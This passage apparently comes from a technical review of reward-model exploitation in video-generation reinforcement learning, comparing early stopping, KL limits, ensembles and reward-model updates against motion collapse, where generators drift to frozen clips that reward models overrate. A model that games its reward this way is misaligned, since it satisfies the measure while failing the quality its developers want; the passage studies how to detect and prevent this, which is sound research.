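A long round also takes about two weeks on 128 GPUs, or some 43,000 GPU-hours if all of them run throughout. In latent space, motion can collapse within 50 updates, so changing the reward model only between rounds would be far too late to prevent it.

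### Early stopping, KL limits and ensembles

Early stopping takes the least compute of these remedies. In Su and colleagues' slower run without the kernel anchor, stopping at step 300 would have given an average of 83.6, higher than either listed run with the anchor and close to CoRe's headline result. But it is hard to tell during training when to stop, because the reward can't be used to decide. In an extra round of Dual-IPO on Wan2.1, the reward kept rising while VBench went from 88.32 to 88.33. Yang and colleagues therefore stop when VBench and human ratings no longer improve, although VBench gives motion so little weight that its score may be slow to reflect motion problems.

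The best stopping point also varies with the reward, even for the same generator and prompts. In *Diffusion-DRF*, training with the many-question judge took three times as many steps to reach its best result as training with VideoAlign. When the judge used longer explanations, the score fell from 54.85 at step 2,000 to 51.89 at step 3,000. Training with PickScore only made the generator worse.

A KL limit keeps the generator close to its starting point, so it is less likely to produce outputs unfamiliar to the reward model. In Gao and colleagues' text experiments, a stronger KL penalty had much the same effect as stopping training early. PhyMotion's video training included a KL penalty, but motion still fell sharply. The flow-matching loss in CoRe has a similar purpose, though it draws the generator towards a dataset instead of its own starting point. In Su and colleagues' fixed-reward runs,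 this loss slowed the failure without reliably preventing it.

KL limits can also add up when training proceeds in rounds. If each round treats the previous generator as its reference model, the exact solution after $K$ rounds is

$$\pi_K(y\mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{r_1(x,y)+\dots+r_K(x,y)}{\beta}\right)$$

where $r_k$ is the reward in round $k$. In the two-quality Gaussian example with $\rho = -0.4$, a round with a divergence of 0.5 costs 4 points of motion. Three such rounds cost 12 points, and the total divergence from the original generator is 4.5, although each round kept within its limit. A developer who updates the reward this way should also measure the distance from the original generator.

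An ensemble consists of several separately trained reward models whose scores a developer combines cautiously, for example by taking the lowest. If three models give an unfamiliar clip 9, 8 and 2, the ensemble scores it 2, so optimisation no longer favours it. This helps when the models make different mistakes. But if all three learned from annotators who preferred still clips, they may all give a frozen clip a 9. Su and colleagues discuss ensembles as a way to make a reward harder to exploit, but they don't test one. They object that the members stay fixed while the generator changes, so its clips can become unlike those any member was trained on.

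### Errors that new clips can correct

Updating can correct an error that the original labels did not cover. Suppose annotators ignored motion, but the good clips move naturally and the generator has begun to produce frozen ones. In CoRe, the frozen clips lose every comparison with the good clips, so the head can learn to score stillness lower without any label for motion. In Dual-IPO, the reward model labels the new clips itself. If it overrates frozen clips, its new labels will repeat the error, and only the checks against human labels and VBench might reveal it.

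This correction depends on the good clips having the quality in question. If the good clips barely move, comparing the generator's clips with them can teach the head to prefer stillness. Su and colleagues resumed one of their runs without the kernel anchor at step 300, replacing the VideoDPO pairs with motion pairs from VisionReward. By step 400, dynamic degree was 47.2, against 77.8 in the run that kept the VideoDPO pairs. Wu and colleagues found that human preference in VisionReward's data correlates negatively with object motion, so the new pairs may have made the problem worse, though this is a single comparison.

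The network's features also have to encode the difference. In Li, Gao and colleagues' tests on edited videos, a linear probe could not distinguish hold-2 clips from their originals. A head built on such features would give both versions nearly the same score, however many updates it received. CoRe trains only the head on these comparisons. The underlying blocks change along with the generator, but the head's loss doesn't train them to detect stutter.

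Clip length is a stricter limit for slow changes, such as the coat that turns blue. CoRe's evaluation clips last about five seconds, and if its training clips are equally short, no number of updates will help. The reward model would need longer clips from both the dataset and the generator, and features that retain the coat's colour while the woman is out of sight.
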